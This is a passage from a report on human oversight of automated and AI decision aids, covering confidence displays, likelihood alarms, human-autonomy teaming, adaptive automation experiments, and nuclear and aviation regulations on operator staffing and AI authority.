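In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether confidence information would help pilots recognise wrong advice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012) puts at 70 percent in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other half saw a confidence figure that the aid kept updating, and the figure's four previous values.

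Pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Price reports that the group without updates made about twice as many errors and was more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when workload was high.

Seeing an aid's confidence change can help a pilot identify its wrong recommendations in a way that knowing it is right 70 percent of the time does not. It may also have made pilots more willing to abandon a failing response, because they could see that the aid's diagnosis had been doubtful from the start.

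McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". The experiment therefore supports displaying well-calibrated confidence, but it does not show what pilots would do with a high confidence figure when the advice was wrong. The pilots in the experiment also met icing far more often than they would on normal airline flights, so they had more reason to watch the display and more practice using it.

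The pilots also had to monitor a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display had not added to the demands on pilots' attention. Price objects that no difference between the groups can be detected when both miss every failure. The result does show that pilots can make better decisions about one system without getting better at noticing faults in another.

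### Alarms that state a likelihood

Unlike an ordinary alarm, which is either on or off, a *likelihood alarm* has several states, such as a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who had to keep a moving target centred while watching a numerical display for signals. The alarms could improve how participants divided their attention without necessarily giving them more to attend to.

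*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared alarms with two, three and four stages in a simplified chemical plant task. Forty-four students calculated chemical orders while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to click a repair button, with no other information about the container. They had first practised on another 100 containers and learned how often each kind of alert was right.

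All three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and each gave 68 alerts. They differed only in how they labelled them:

| System | Message about the container's molecular weight | Alerts | Share that were real | Alerts participants acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | "too high" | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | "potentially too high" | 52 | 29% | 12 |
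| Four-stage | "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | "probably too high" | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | "potentially too high" | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants with the two-stage alarm ignored nearly half of the alerts and had no way to tell which were real. With more stages, they acted on every red alarm and ignored mostly the weaker warnings. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four.

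The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, while the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. About 29 of the 68 alerts were real. Participants could not tell real alerts from false ones at the same stage, so the averages imply that they missed roughly 13 real alerts with two stages, 12 with three and 9 with four. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that misses matter more for safety than unnecessary repairs.

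The payment scheme probably encouraged these misses. Participants lost two points for either an unnecessary repair or a missed fault, so by the override rule they should have acted only on alerts with at least a 50 percent chance of being real. Ignoring the weakest warnings was therefore the right choice. In a plant where a missed fault does 100 times as much harm as a needless response, operators should act on any alert with more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. Operators there who ignored yellow warnings, as the students did, would miss about six real faults in every 34 warnings.

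Participants treated the four-stage alarm's weakest warning almost as if it were a green light, so they may in effect have reduced the four stages to two. This may be another, simpler reason the alarm helped. If so, a two-stage alarm with a stricter threshold could work as well, without operators having to learn more colours.

Likelihood alarms have not always helped pilots. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. Three levels of alert brought no benefit over two. The extra level may have given the pilots less new information than it gave the students in the chemical plant task, because a pilot can check the traffic display to judge whether a conflict is real, while those students had only the alert.

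### How closely people follow the number

Operators could make poor use of calibrated confidence by ignoring it or by giving up their own judgement. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested this with 41 students who looked for hidden military targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. On most trials, an aid then gave a confidence of 75, 50 or 25 percent that a target was present, and these figures were accurate.

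With clear images, the students reported a target on 77 percent of trials when the aid's confidence was 75 percent, 52 percent when it was 50 percent and 34 percent when it was 25 percent. High confidence also led them to report targets that were not there. They did so on 63 percent of trials without a target when the aid's confidence was 75 percent, compared with 36 percent when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss see this as a form of automation bias.

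Calibrated confidence should produce some increase in false alarms. When a target is present three times in four and both errors are equally bad, someone who always reports a target will be right 75 percent of the time and wrong on every trial without one. At 75 percent confidence, the reported averages imply that the students were right on only about 70 percent of trials with clear images and about 64 percent with poor ones. They would have done better by reporting a target on every one of these trials, as Wiczorek and Meyer's point about under-reliance suggests.

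The aid's reputation also affected students' decisions. Spain and Bliss described it to some students as an advanced system and to others as an obsolete one, although its confidence figures were equally accurate for both groups. When the images were poor and the aid showed 75 percent confidence, students who thought it was advanced reported a target on 85 percent of trials, compared with 74 percent for those who thought it was obsolete. Operators who have heard that a new AI is exceptionally capable may therefore read the same figure differently from those who have heard about its faults.

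In other tasks, a confidence display may make no difference. Price had people use an aid to choose prescription drug plans and showed its confidence in several forms, including facial expressions. Participants who saw these displays did not trust the aid differently or make better decisions than participants who saw none. This task differs greatly from flying through ice, but the comparison with no display is useful because without it Price might have concluded that all the displays worked equally well.

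### Saying what is uncertain

Operators cannot tell from a percentage where the doubt comes from. In Mercado and colleagues' (2016) *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, the experiment with two plans for unmanned vehicles, the software agent's advice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as new intelligence. One version of the display showed the source of the doubt by adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and making the relevant vehicle icon transparent.

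According to Bhaskara, participants rejected wrong advice 67 percent of the time when the display gave only the agent's reasons, and 81 percent of the time when it also showed uncertainty. They accepted correct advice about equally often with either display. This is unusual because measures that make people more suspicious tend to increase both correct and mistaken overrides. A note about fog may have avoided an increase in mistaken overrides by directing participants to something specific they could check.

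Operators improve on an AI only if they override its wrong advice sufficiently more often than its right advice. If participants kept overriding at the same rates, those who saw the agent's uncertainty would improve on it only if its accuracy was below about 88 percent. For those who saw only its reasons, the limit would be about 84 percent. Many automated systems are more accurate than both limits, and participants would probably check less if the agent were wrong once in 1,000 missions instead of three times in eight.

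Researchers disagree about whether people like displays that show uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues found that adding uncertainty did not change how usable participants found the interface. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), by Stowers and colleagues, participants rated a similar interface least usable when it showed uncertainty, although they performed better. Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

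Two differences between the displays could explain the ratings. Stowers and colleagues added information about uncertainty to a screen that already showed projected outcomes, so participants had more to read. The added statements also mentioned the agent's assumptions, for example that a search would quickly find the missing man. Stating an assumption may make a plan look less appealing, but an operator who knows the search is likely to be slow needs to see it. A low usability score is therefore a reason to improve the wording or layout, but not to remove the warning.

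Showing uncertainty seems to affect trust less than it affects decisions. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two studies, reports that trust rose with transparency up to a point, but that also showing uncertainty did not raise it further. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty may reduce trust. Lower trust is appropriate if the agent is often wrong.

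Showing uncertainty can also make a display harder to understand. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, participants supervised a robot whose display showed predicted resource use as red blocks. The predictions improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning and of what would happen next. When the display also used half-transparent blocks to show uncertainty, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. The blocks may have been hard to interpret, or there may have been too much on the screen.

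### Design principles

Designers should show the system's confidence in each recommendation, since this worked better for pilots in the icing experiment than one overall reliability figure. They should first check how well calibrated this confidence is, separately for routine operation and disturbances. If they have data on too few disturbances to do this, it would be more honest to warn operators that the system has little relevant experience than to show a precise percentage.

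The display should also name the source of the uncertainty where the software can identify it, because this helped Mercado's participants reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. In a control room, "level sensors A and B disagree" would be more useful than "72% confident" because operators can use it to choose an independent check.

The system should update the confidence it displays while the operator is acting on its advice. In McGuirl and Sarter's study, pilots who had updated confidence information were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. A figure shown only with the original recommendation would not reflect later changes in conditions. The earlier icing study also supports showing the condition the system has detected, rather than simply issuing a command, where the advice may be wrong.

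A few alarm levels are probably enough. Four levels reduced errors in the chemical plant task, but participants used them much like two, and student pilots gained nothing from a third level. Each level should correspond to a different action, such as "respond now" or "check a second instrument". The boundary between levels should depend on how harmful it would be to miss a fault and how harmful it would be to respond needlessly. Designers should not let operators learn to ignore yellow lights if nearly one yellow warning in five is real.

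Price's results show that tests with operators need a comparison group that sees no confidence information. The tests should also include wrong advice shown with high confidence, because otherwise researchers cannot learn how operators respond when calibration fails. Researchers should score missed faults separately from needless interventions. They should also give operators other equipment to monitor, since every pilot in the icing experiment missed the equipment failure.

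The best display may also depend on how reliable the automation is. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compares two-level alarms, four-level alarms and automated decisions at different levels of reliability in subway security. A similar experiment with licensed reactor crews would need to include an AI that is almost always right, because operators would have the least practice overriding it.

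## Human-autonomy teaming

Better displays help operators check a machine's work, but the operators still only supervise it. *Human-autonomy teaming* is a design approach in which people and automated agents have interdependent roles and coordinate towards a shared goal. The supervisor of an ordinary controller sets a target and watches the result. In a team, the operator and the machine would also have to predict each other's actions, share relevant information, and adjust when plans change. If this worked, the operator would already understand the situation when the machine failed.

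### What makes a machine a team member

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2020) reviews only experiments that meet its definition of human-autonomy teaming. People and machines must depend on each other for both the work and its outcome, and people must recognise each machine as a team member with its own role. The machine must also have some independence, defined as at least level five on a ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the machine proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level six, it acts unless someone vetoes the action in time, and from level seven it acts without asking.

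*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for collaboration that is highly interdependent and also involves social bonding. That definition would exclude almost everything in a cockpit or control room.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, started from how people work together. They list four requirements:

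- **A basic compact:** everyone agrees, often tacitly, to work together, and anyone who is about to drop out warns the others.
- **Mutual predictability:** each member can anticipate what the others will do.
- **Mutual directability:** members can change each other's actions as conditions change.
- **Common ground:** members maintain the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair them when they diverge.

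Klein and his colleagues conceded that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter such a compact, and compared future agents to a young child or a novice on a team. Language models now converse far more fluently than the software of 2004, but they still cannot warn anyone of their own failures if they do not detect them.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. These requirements are close to transparency and the ability to override, so much of the advice on teaming also applies to ordinary supervision. Teaming also requires the machine to keep track of the operator.

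### Three hard cases

An autopilot has a distinct role and can change modes without a command, but it communicates poorly. Klein and colleagues note that when automation masks the effects of ice on the wings, the crew may learn of the problem only as the automation nears its limits. A human co-pilot who had to push harder and harder on the controls would probably tell the rest of the crew.

An autopilot could do the same without being much of a teammate, for example by displaying "using 80 percent of available roll control". Deciding when to interrupt the crew is harder. Klein and his co-authors warn that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound either too late or too early, and therefore too often.

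Some US Air Force F-16 fighters have a collision-avoidance system that takes control when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not acted. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without waiting for consent, because the pilot may be unconscious. The system has a clear role, a shared goal and a high degree of independence, so it could meet O'Neill's definition if pilots regard it as a team member. However, it hardly communicates, and it reverses the safeguard argument because the machine steps in when the person fails. It also conflicts with the rule in *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) that an AI teammate should not take control from a human. That rule seems too strict for failures that leave no time for discussion.

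An AI adviser that asks questions comes closest to the everyday idea of a teammate. For example, it might ask whether a reactor operator left a standby pump off deliberately. The answer may reveal an oversight or a maintenance job that the AI had no record of. But if each exchange takes ten seconds, 20 of them would occupy an operator for more than three minutes of a disturbance. Klein and colleagues therefore require team members to limit the time and effort that coordination takes.

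### The case against calling it a teammate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to describe AI as a powerful tool rather than a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives two of the reasons: the teammate metaphor makes it unclear who is responsible, and it can lead people either to trust the machine too much or to reject it. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) adds a third, that the metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do better. The worry about responsibility is serious in a nuclear plant. If an AI "teammate" recommends closing the wrong valve, investigators who divide the blame between the AI and the operator may overlook the company that installed the system.

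Defenders of the term "team" reply that members need not be equal. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* points out that people in human teams also differ in ability, responsibility and authority. A captain and a first officer are a team, although only the captain commands the aircraft. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a relationship modelled on soldiers and military dogs, in which the handler gives the orders and bears responsibility for the outcome. On this view, the coordination that designers must provide for matters more than the word "team".

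That reply only partly answers the worry about trust. O'Neill and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Clifford Nass and others in which people who were interdependent with a computer rated its information more highly, and conformed to it more, than people who were not. If interdependence itself makes people defer, avoiding the word "teammate" will not solve the problem. O'Neill and colleagues also cite experiments in which people performed better when they saw the machine as a teammate rather than a tool. Both results could be right, since greater deference improves performance as long as the machine is usually correct.

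### What the experiments cover

O'Neill and colleagues found 76 studies that met their definition. All were simulations, and 57 involved military or emergency tasks. Thirty-three used one of two test environments, one for photographing targets with a drone and the other for supervising robots and convoys. Most studies had a single machine agent, and in some of these a hidden experimenter played the agent.

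All-human teams almost always did better than teams that included a machine. They gave each other more updates without being asked and had to repeat fewer requests. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* likewise reports that mixed teams score lower on coordinated awareness, partly because artificial agents fail to anticipate what others need, especially during unexpected events, when a safeguard matters most.

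Agents with more independence generally improved results, but in 11 of the 15 studies that varied independence, the more independent agent did more of the work, so better performance in those studies is weak evidence of better coordination. Teams of people and agents did worse when the agent was unreliable, though people who knew about its weaknesses coped better.

The review does not report how many of these studies used professional operators or how many included a machine failure, although both numbers would help in judging operators as a safeguard. It classifies studies by features such as setting, difficulty and team composition. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) list 104 experiments by year, country, topic and field, but they do not report these numbers either. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and they call for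 longer studies in real workplaces.

### Adaptive automation

*Adaptive automation* changes what the machine does as conditions change, for example by taking over a task when the operator is overloaded and handing it back later. In *adaptable* automation, the operator decides when to switch. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combines 35 studies of both kinds and reports these benefits, measured in Hedges' g:

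| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures deserve little weight. Johnson gives them only as approximations, and all three intervals are exactly 0.5 wide, which would be unlikely for different outcomes. The comparison groups include both fixed automation and manual work, so some of the benefit may come from having automation at all. The safety category combines recovery from failures with measures of situation awareness, so a positive average does not establish that operators handled failures better. The paper has only one author but describes reviewers who settled disagreements about which studies to include.

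Johnson reports the largest benefits from systems that switched in response to the operator's state, such as high workload, and the smallest and least consistent benefits from those that stepped in when performance slipped. In some experiments, a system of the second kind made operators more tired and anxious.

Klein and colleagues had warned of another drawback, that a machine becomes harder to predict when it adapts to its operator. Letting the operator control delegation avoids some of this unpredictability, but at Idaho recovery after a fault was still slower.

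### The US Army study

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested how such a system should hand over tasks and how much it should explain. They recruited 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulation, responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a moving target and managing fuel at the same time.

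A computer model estimated workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate got too high, the system chose a task to automate. In the voluntary sessions, it suggested the change and the pilot decided whether to accept it. In the forced sessions, it made the change itself, and the pilot could not reverse it. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, while the opaque display had only the automation switches.

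From time to time the simulation froze and asked questions. Some tested *comprehension*, such as which tasks had been automated, and others tested *projection*, the ability to anticipate what would happen next. The average results were:

| Measure (higher is better) | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
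| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score (0 to 100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Voluntary handovers clearly improved comprehension and the radio score. Part of the comprehension gain may come from the test itself, because a pilot who has just chosen to automate a task will more easily remember which one it was. Voluntary handovers slightly lowered scores on *perception* questions about the current state of the display.

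Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays increased workload and weakened projection, and they recommend opaque displays as the default. But their averages for projection and multitasking favour the transparent display, and pilots also did slightly better on the warning lights with it. Pilots' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between the displays. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. Misreading those scores could explain their conclusion about multitasking, but not the one about projection, because they did not reverse the projection scores. Comprehension is the main result in the table that favours the opaque display. Until the researchers resolve the discrepancy, the study is weak support for hiding information from pilots.

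After voluntary handovers, pilots spent about half as much time watching the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But the automation performed most tasks at only about 80 percent, roughly the level of a novice, so the pilots may instead have been complacent. The experiment did not include a sudden automation failure, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

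### Keeping the operator's judgement in use

Some designs, called *operator-first*, try to keep operators engaged by having them record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. With the 99-percent-accurate model and the 90-percent-accurate operator from the earlier example, nine out of ten of the model's errors would cause disagreements. The model would still be right in most disagreements, so a crew should not simply accept the operator's diagnosis, but it could concentrate its independent checks on those cases.

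Experiments partly support asking operators for their own judgment before showing them the computer's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people on decisions with AI advice. Designs that made people think for themselves, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In the 1990s, Philip Smith and colleagues at Ohio State University studied professionals planning flights around bad weather. More of them accepted a poor route when the computer proposed it at the start than when they had to sketch their own. Flight planners have time to do this, but an operator with only seconds to act cannot write down a diagnosis first.

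A *critiquing* system leaves the plan to the operator and comments only if it finds a problem. The operator has to stay involved because the system gives no answer to accept, and if it misses a problem, the operator may still catch it. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested this in the 1990s with medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood samples. Those who received critiques made fewer misdiagnoses than those who used the same software with the critiques switched off. Reactor crews might benefit too, but they will learn to ignore a system that often objects to sound plans, as they would a frequent false alarm. People also rejected more good advice when an AI played devil's advocate.

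*Adaptive procedures* would change the steps on screen to suit the plant's state, or leave more of them to the operator when the workload is low. The evidence for them is mostly indirect. Handing tasks back at intervals caused no lasting loss of performance in the 1992 experiment, and the Army results support asking before a handover. Halden's experiment with licensed reactor crews compared fixed degrees of procedure automation, so it did not test adaptation. It is also unclear whether adaptive procedures preserve skill. Only two of the studies in Johnson's analysis tested people on manual work afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

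## Where rules require a human who can intervene

Regulators decide whether a hazardous system may run without a person able to intervene. Some rules require evidence that this person would prevent harm, while others require only a qualified person on duty or a way to stop the machine.

### Two classes of reactor

Older US rules set the minimum number of licensed operators per shift in a table. A plant with a single running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators, whatever its design, and a company that wants fewer has to ask the NRC for an exemption. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations instead lets a company justify its own staffing plan. The framework is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

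eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, divides Part 53 plants into two classes. A *self-reliant-mitigation facility* can deal with accidents without help from its operators. Every other plant is an *interaction-dependent-mitigation facility*.

To count as self-reliant, a plant must meet the five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). Under the first three, the plant's safety limits, risk analysis and division of tasks must not depend on human action. The fourth requires that credible human errors cannot disable the safety features and that equipment failures do not call for manual operation. The fifth requires adequate layers of protection without any important human action.

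The fourth criterion addresses mistaken overrides. Even if a plant's automation could handle every accident when left alone, the plant would not be self-reliant if its operators could mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, as operators did at Three Mile Island.

The two classes have different staffing requirements, which eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) sets out:

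| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who works the controls | Operators and senior operators with individual licences | "Generally licensed" operators, whom the rules license as a group |
| What the staffing plan must show | Enough qualified operators to maintain the safety functions, with support from human factors analysis | Enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, with someone responsible at all times |
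| Ability to shut down the reactor | Immediately, from the operator's location | Immediately, from the operator's location |

Both classes also need displays that show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, which the Three Mile Island crew lacked.

Generally licensed operators must be able to evaluate an emergency, shut down the reactor, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), which republishes the regulation. The company must also keep the design within the five criteria, so a later modification that made the plant depend on its operators would break the rule.

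Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), even a self-reliant plant generally needs a licensed operator with no other duties to supervise refuelling, unless the reactor refuels while running. But a reactor may automatically change its power to follow demand without an operator overseeing it, if an automatic system can block demands that would threaten safety. The NRC did not previously allow such automatic load following.

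The class also affects how closely the NRC reviews the design. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that reviewers look hardest at the areas where people contribute most to safety, such as new staffing models. During *integrated system validation*, the applicant has operators handle realistic normal and abnormal scenarios and checks their workload and performance. This tests whether the crew can do the job, but it cannot show how often they would do it after a year in which nothing went wrong.

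For a self-reliant plant, the NRC instead tests the claim that nobody needs to intervene. Engineers can check much of this by analysing and testing equipment, which is easier than predicting what people will do, but their analysis covers only the events they thought of.

### Microreactors and the unforeseen event

In May 2026 the NRC proposed a further framework, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Designs range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and the NRC expects companies to mass-produce them, some for remote sites (*Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, 2026). A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. Part 57 was still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had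 finalised a different rule, its first major reactor rule under that order.

Part 57 would class a plant as *operator-dependent* if operators have to act to keep radiation doses within a limit, and the NRC would evaluate and license each operator. Other plants would be *operator-independent*, and their operators would work under a general licence.

This test is simpler than Part 53's five criteria and leaves human error to a separate provision. Part 57 would require state-of-the-art control room design only where operators have to act, or where a credible operating or maintenance error could push doses over the limit. A plant could therefore apparently count as operator-independent even if a human error could cause an excessive dose.

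Operators at these plants would face fewer checks than those at today's reactors. They would not need a medical examination, and their employer would test them using methods that the NRC had approved. The employer could train them without a full-scope simulator. The NRC would inspect the training programme but would not have to approve it first. It would require less because it does not expect these operators to have any part in the plant's safety functions.

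Yet the same operators could authorise departures from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency. The NRC explains that it cannot predict every scenario a plant might face, so someone qualified should be able to depart from the rules to protect the public. This is reasonable, but it means that operators do have a safety role, in situations nobody has analysed. They get the hardest decisions and the least preparation for them, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

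The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association with more than 3,400 members, also holds in its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) that even fully automated plants will depend on people to diagnose problems and manage shutdowns in events that designers did not foresee. It supported Part 53 but asked the NRC to keep its existing human factors rules, including those on operator licensing and fitness for duty. For small reactors, it wanted rules that specifically address minimal staffing, greater reliance on AI, remote oversight of several reactors, and the maintenance of passive safety systems. It asked for careful testing of whether AI systems support effective human oversight.

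The society approved its statement in January, before the NRC published the proposal. The proposal meets some of these requests. It adapts the display requirements that followed Three Mile Island and would require companies to support their staffing plans with human factors analysis. But it would loosen the licensing and training rules that the society wanted to preserve.

The best defence of the NRC's approach is that unforeseen events matter less if the worst possible accident is mild. According to Power Magazine, the NRC could analyse one "maximum hypothetical accident" instead of a long list of scenarios. If even that accident kept doses within the limit, operators could misjudge an unexpected event without seriously harming the public. The argument depends on engineers correctly identifying the worst case, and fails if an accident could release more radioactive material than they assumed.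 For a reactor that holds little radioactive material, identifying the worst case is much easier than listing every way the reactor might fail.

### Operating reactors from a distance

Part 57 would also let companies propose off-site or autonomous operation, according to an NRC summary. The proposal sets how often companies must check their stocks of more highly enriched fuel at unstaffed sites. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors.

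Suppose one operator oversees 20 reactors, and each needs an hour of attention about once every 500 hours. If these events are independent, the chance that a second reactor will need help within an hour of the first is about 4 percent. But a storm, a grid failure or a faulty software update could affect all 20 at once. An operator who copes easily on an average day might then have three minutes for each reactor in the first hour.

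Before Part 53, developers had to argue for such arrangements case by case. In 2021 the NRC accepted NuScale's plan for a crew of three to run up to 12 reactors, after the company tested the crew size in a simulator. Such tests should include simultaneous faults on several units and a fault on one unit while the crew is busy with another, because otherwise they can only show that the crew can manage ordinary conditions.

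The NRC has not settled how to review newer ideas such as remote and autonomous operation. Its slides *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) list both, along with the validation of staffing, among the new regulatory considerations it anticipated. The NRC report *Remote Operations for Advanced Reactors* (2026) identifies human factors problems and recommends what future guidance should cover. A second NRC report, *Autonomous Operations for Advanced Reactors* (2026), defines the terms and assesses where reviewers need guidance. Neither report provides a pass-or-fail test for a proposed control centre.

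Morrow and Hughes Green write that remote operators depend on a communication link that may degrade or come under cyberattack, and that on-site and off-site staff may hesitate or take conflicting actions if they do not know who has authority. They also distinguish a plant where people can only press a shutdown button from one where people may have to intervene in unexpected conditions. The second is much harder to design for, because the operator has to understand what the automation is doing and anticipate its limits.

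If the operator is in another state, even the shutdown button is only as reliable as the communications link. A remotely operated reactor therefore needs on-site protection that works without the link, and the remote operator adds little to safety in emergencies that also cut communications.

A test at Purdue University in Indiana kept this kind of local protection. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that a team adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor, remotely and automatically in real time, which nobody had done before. *Researchers Achieve Remote, Autonomous Power Control Of Research Reactor In Real Time* (Dalton, 2026) adds that the demonstration linked three sites.

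The team first used a digital control loop that adjusted the power automatically, then made the loop more autonomous with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions work best. According to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026), the model simulates how physical forces interact inside the reactor. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout the test.

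This is close to what Bye calls confinement, because the learned model had a narrow task and could not disable the protection around it. The test shows that remote automatic control is technically possible. It provides little evidence about human oversight, because it was meant to control the reactor's power, not to test whether a distant operator would notice a bad command. A low-power research reactor also tolerates errors far better than a commercial plant, with little heat to remove after shutdown.

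### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, which it published in 2023, has three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what people perceive or analyse | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps people choose, for example by ranking airports for a diversion | Makes every decision |
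| 2A | Carries out tasks that a person has assigned to it | Directs the AI and overrides it |
| 2B | Works jointly with a person and adapts the plan | Shares decisions and can still step in |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Cannot override it |

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on AI trustworthiness in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The rules cover AI levels 1 and 2 and address ethics, how developers assure the quality of a learned model, and how people interact with it. EASA intended them as general specifications that later proposals would apply to particular fields of aviation.

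The levels describe who holds authority, which helps in deciding what evidence to demand, but they do not show whether anyone can exercise it. A pilot with a 1B adviser makes every decision but can still be misled, as were the pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message. An AI that only advises may therefore need as much testing with people as one that acts.

European certification rules for large aircraft already partly provide for such testing. Cockpit equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task, and manufacturers commonly show that it does by testing it with pilots in simulators. To test an AI adviser properly, they would also have to give those pilots convincing but wrong advice.

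### Fewer pilots at the controls

Airlines use extra pilots on long flights so that crew members can take turns resting. Under a proposal called *extended minimum-crew operations*, an airliner would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Supporters hoped that better automation would make this as safe as having two pilots at the controls, while lowering costs and allowing longer rest periods.

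EASA commissioned a study of the idea, which ended in 2025 with the conclusion that nobody could adequately demonstrate an equal level of safety with current cockpits. Several problems contributed:

- A lone pilot might become incapacitated or fall asleep, and the aircraft would need a reliable way to detect it.
- The resting pilot might be groggy for some time after waking, a condition called *sleep inertia*.
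- The pilot at the controls would sometimes have to leave for the toilet.
- Nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions.

On Air France flight 447, the captain was resting and returned only after the aircraft had stalled. By then, the second pilot at the controls had noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying to descend. Under the proposal, the pilot flying would have been alone at the controls.

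The same accident shows that a second pilot may not be enough. EASA's study put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, which is sensible when an existing system is very safe. But the rule it left in place mostly requires a second pilot to be present. Airlines train and examine both pilots, yet regulators have never required evidence of how many of one pilot's errors the other catches.

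### When the machine should overrule the person

It can be safer for automation to take over from the operator when a failure leaves a person no chance to intervene, or when the operator is the one who has failed.

The ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters provides the clearest evidence. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft entered a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft told the student to recover, but the system had to pull the aircraft up. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. These claims are stronger than most counts of rescues by pilots, because investigators can be fairly sure that an unconscious pilot in a dive would have hit the ground.

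The designers ranked avoiding collisions below "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to take over, when a conscious pilot would already have pulled up. Waiting reduces needless takeovers, which matter because a pilot who expects them may switch the system off.

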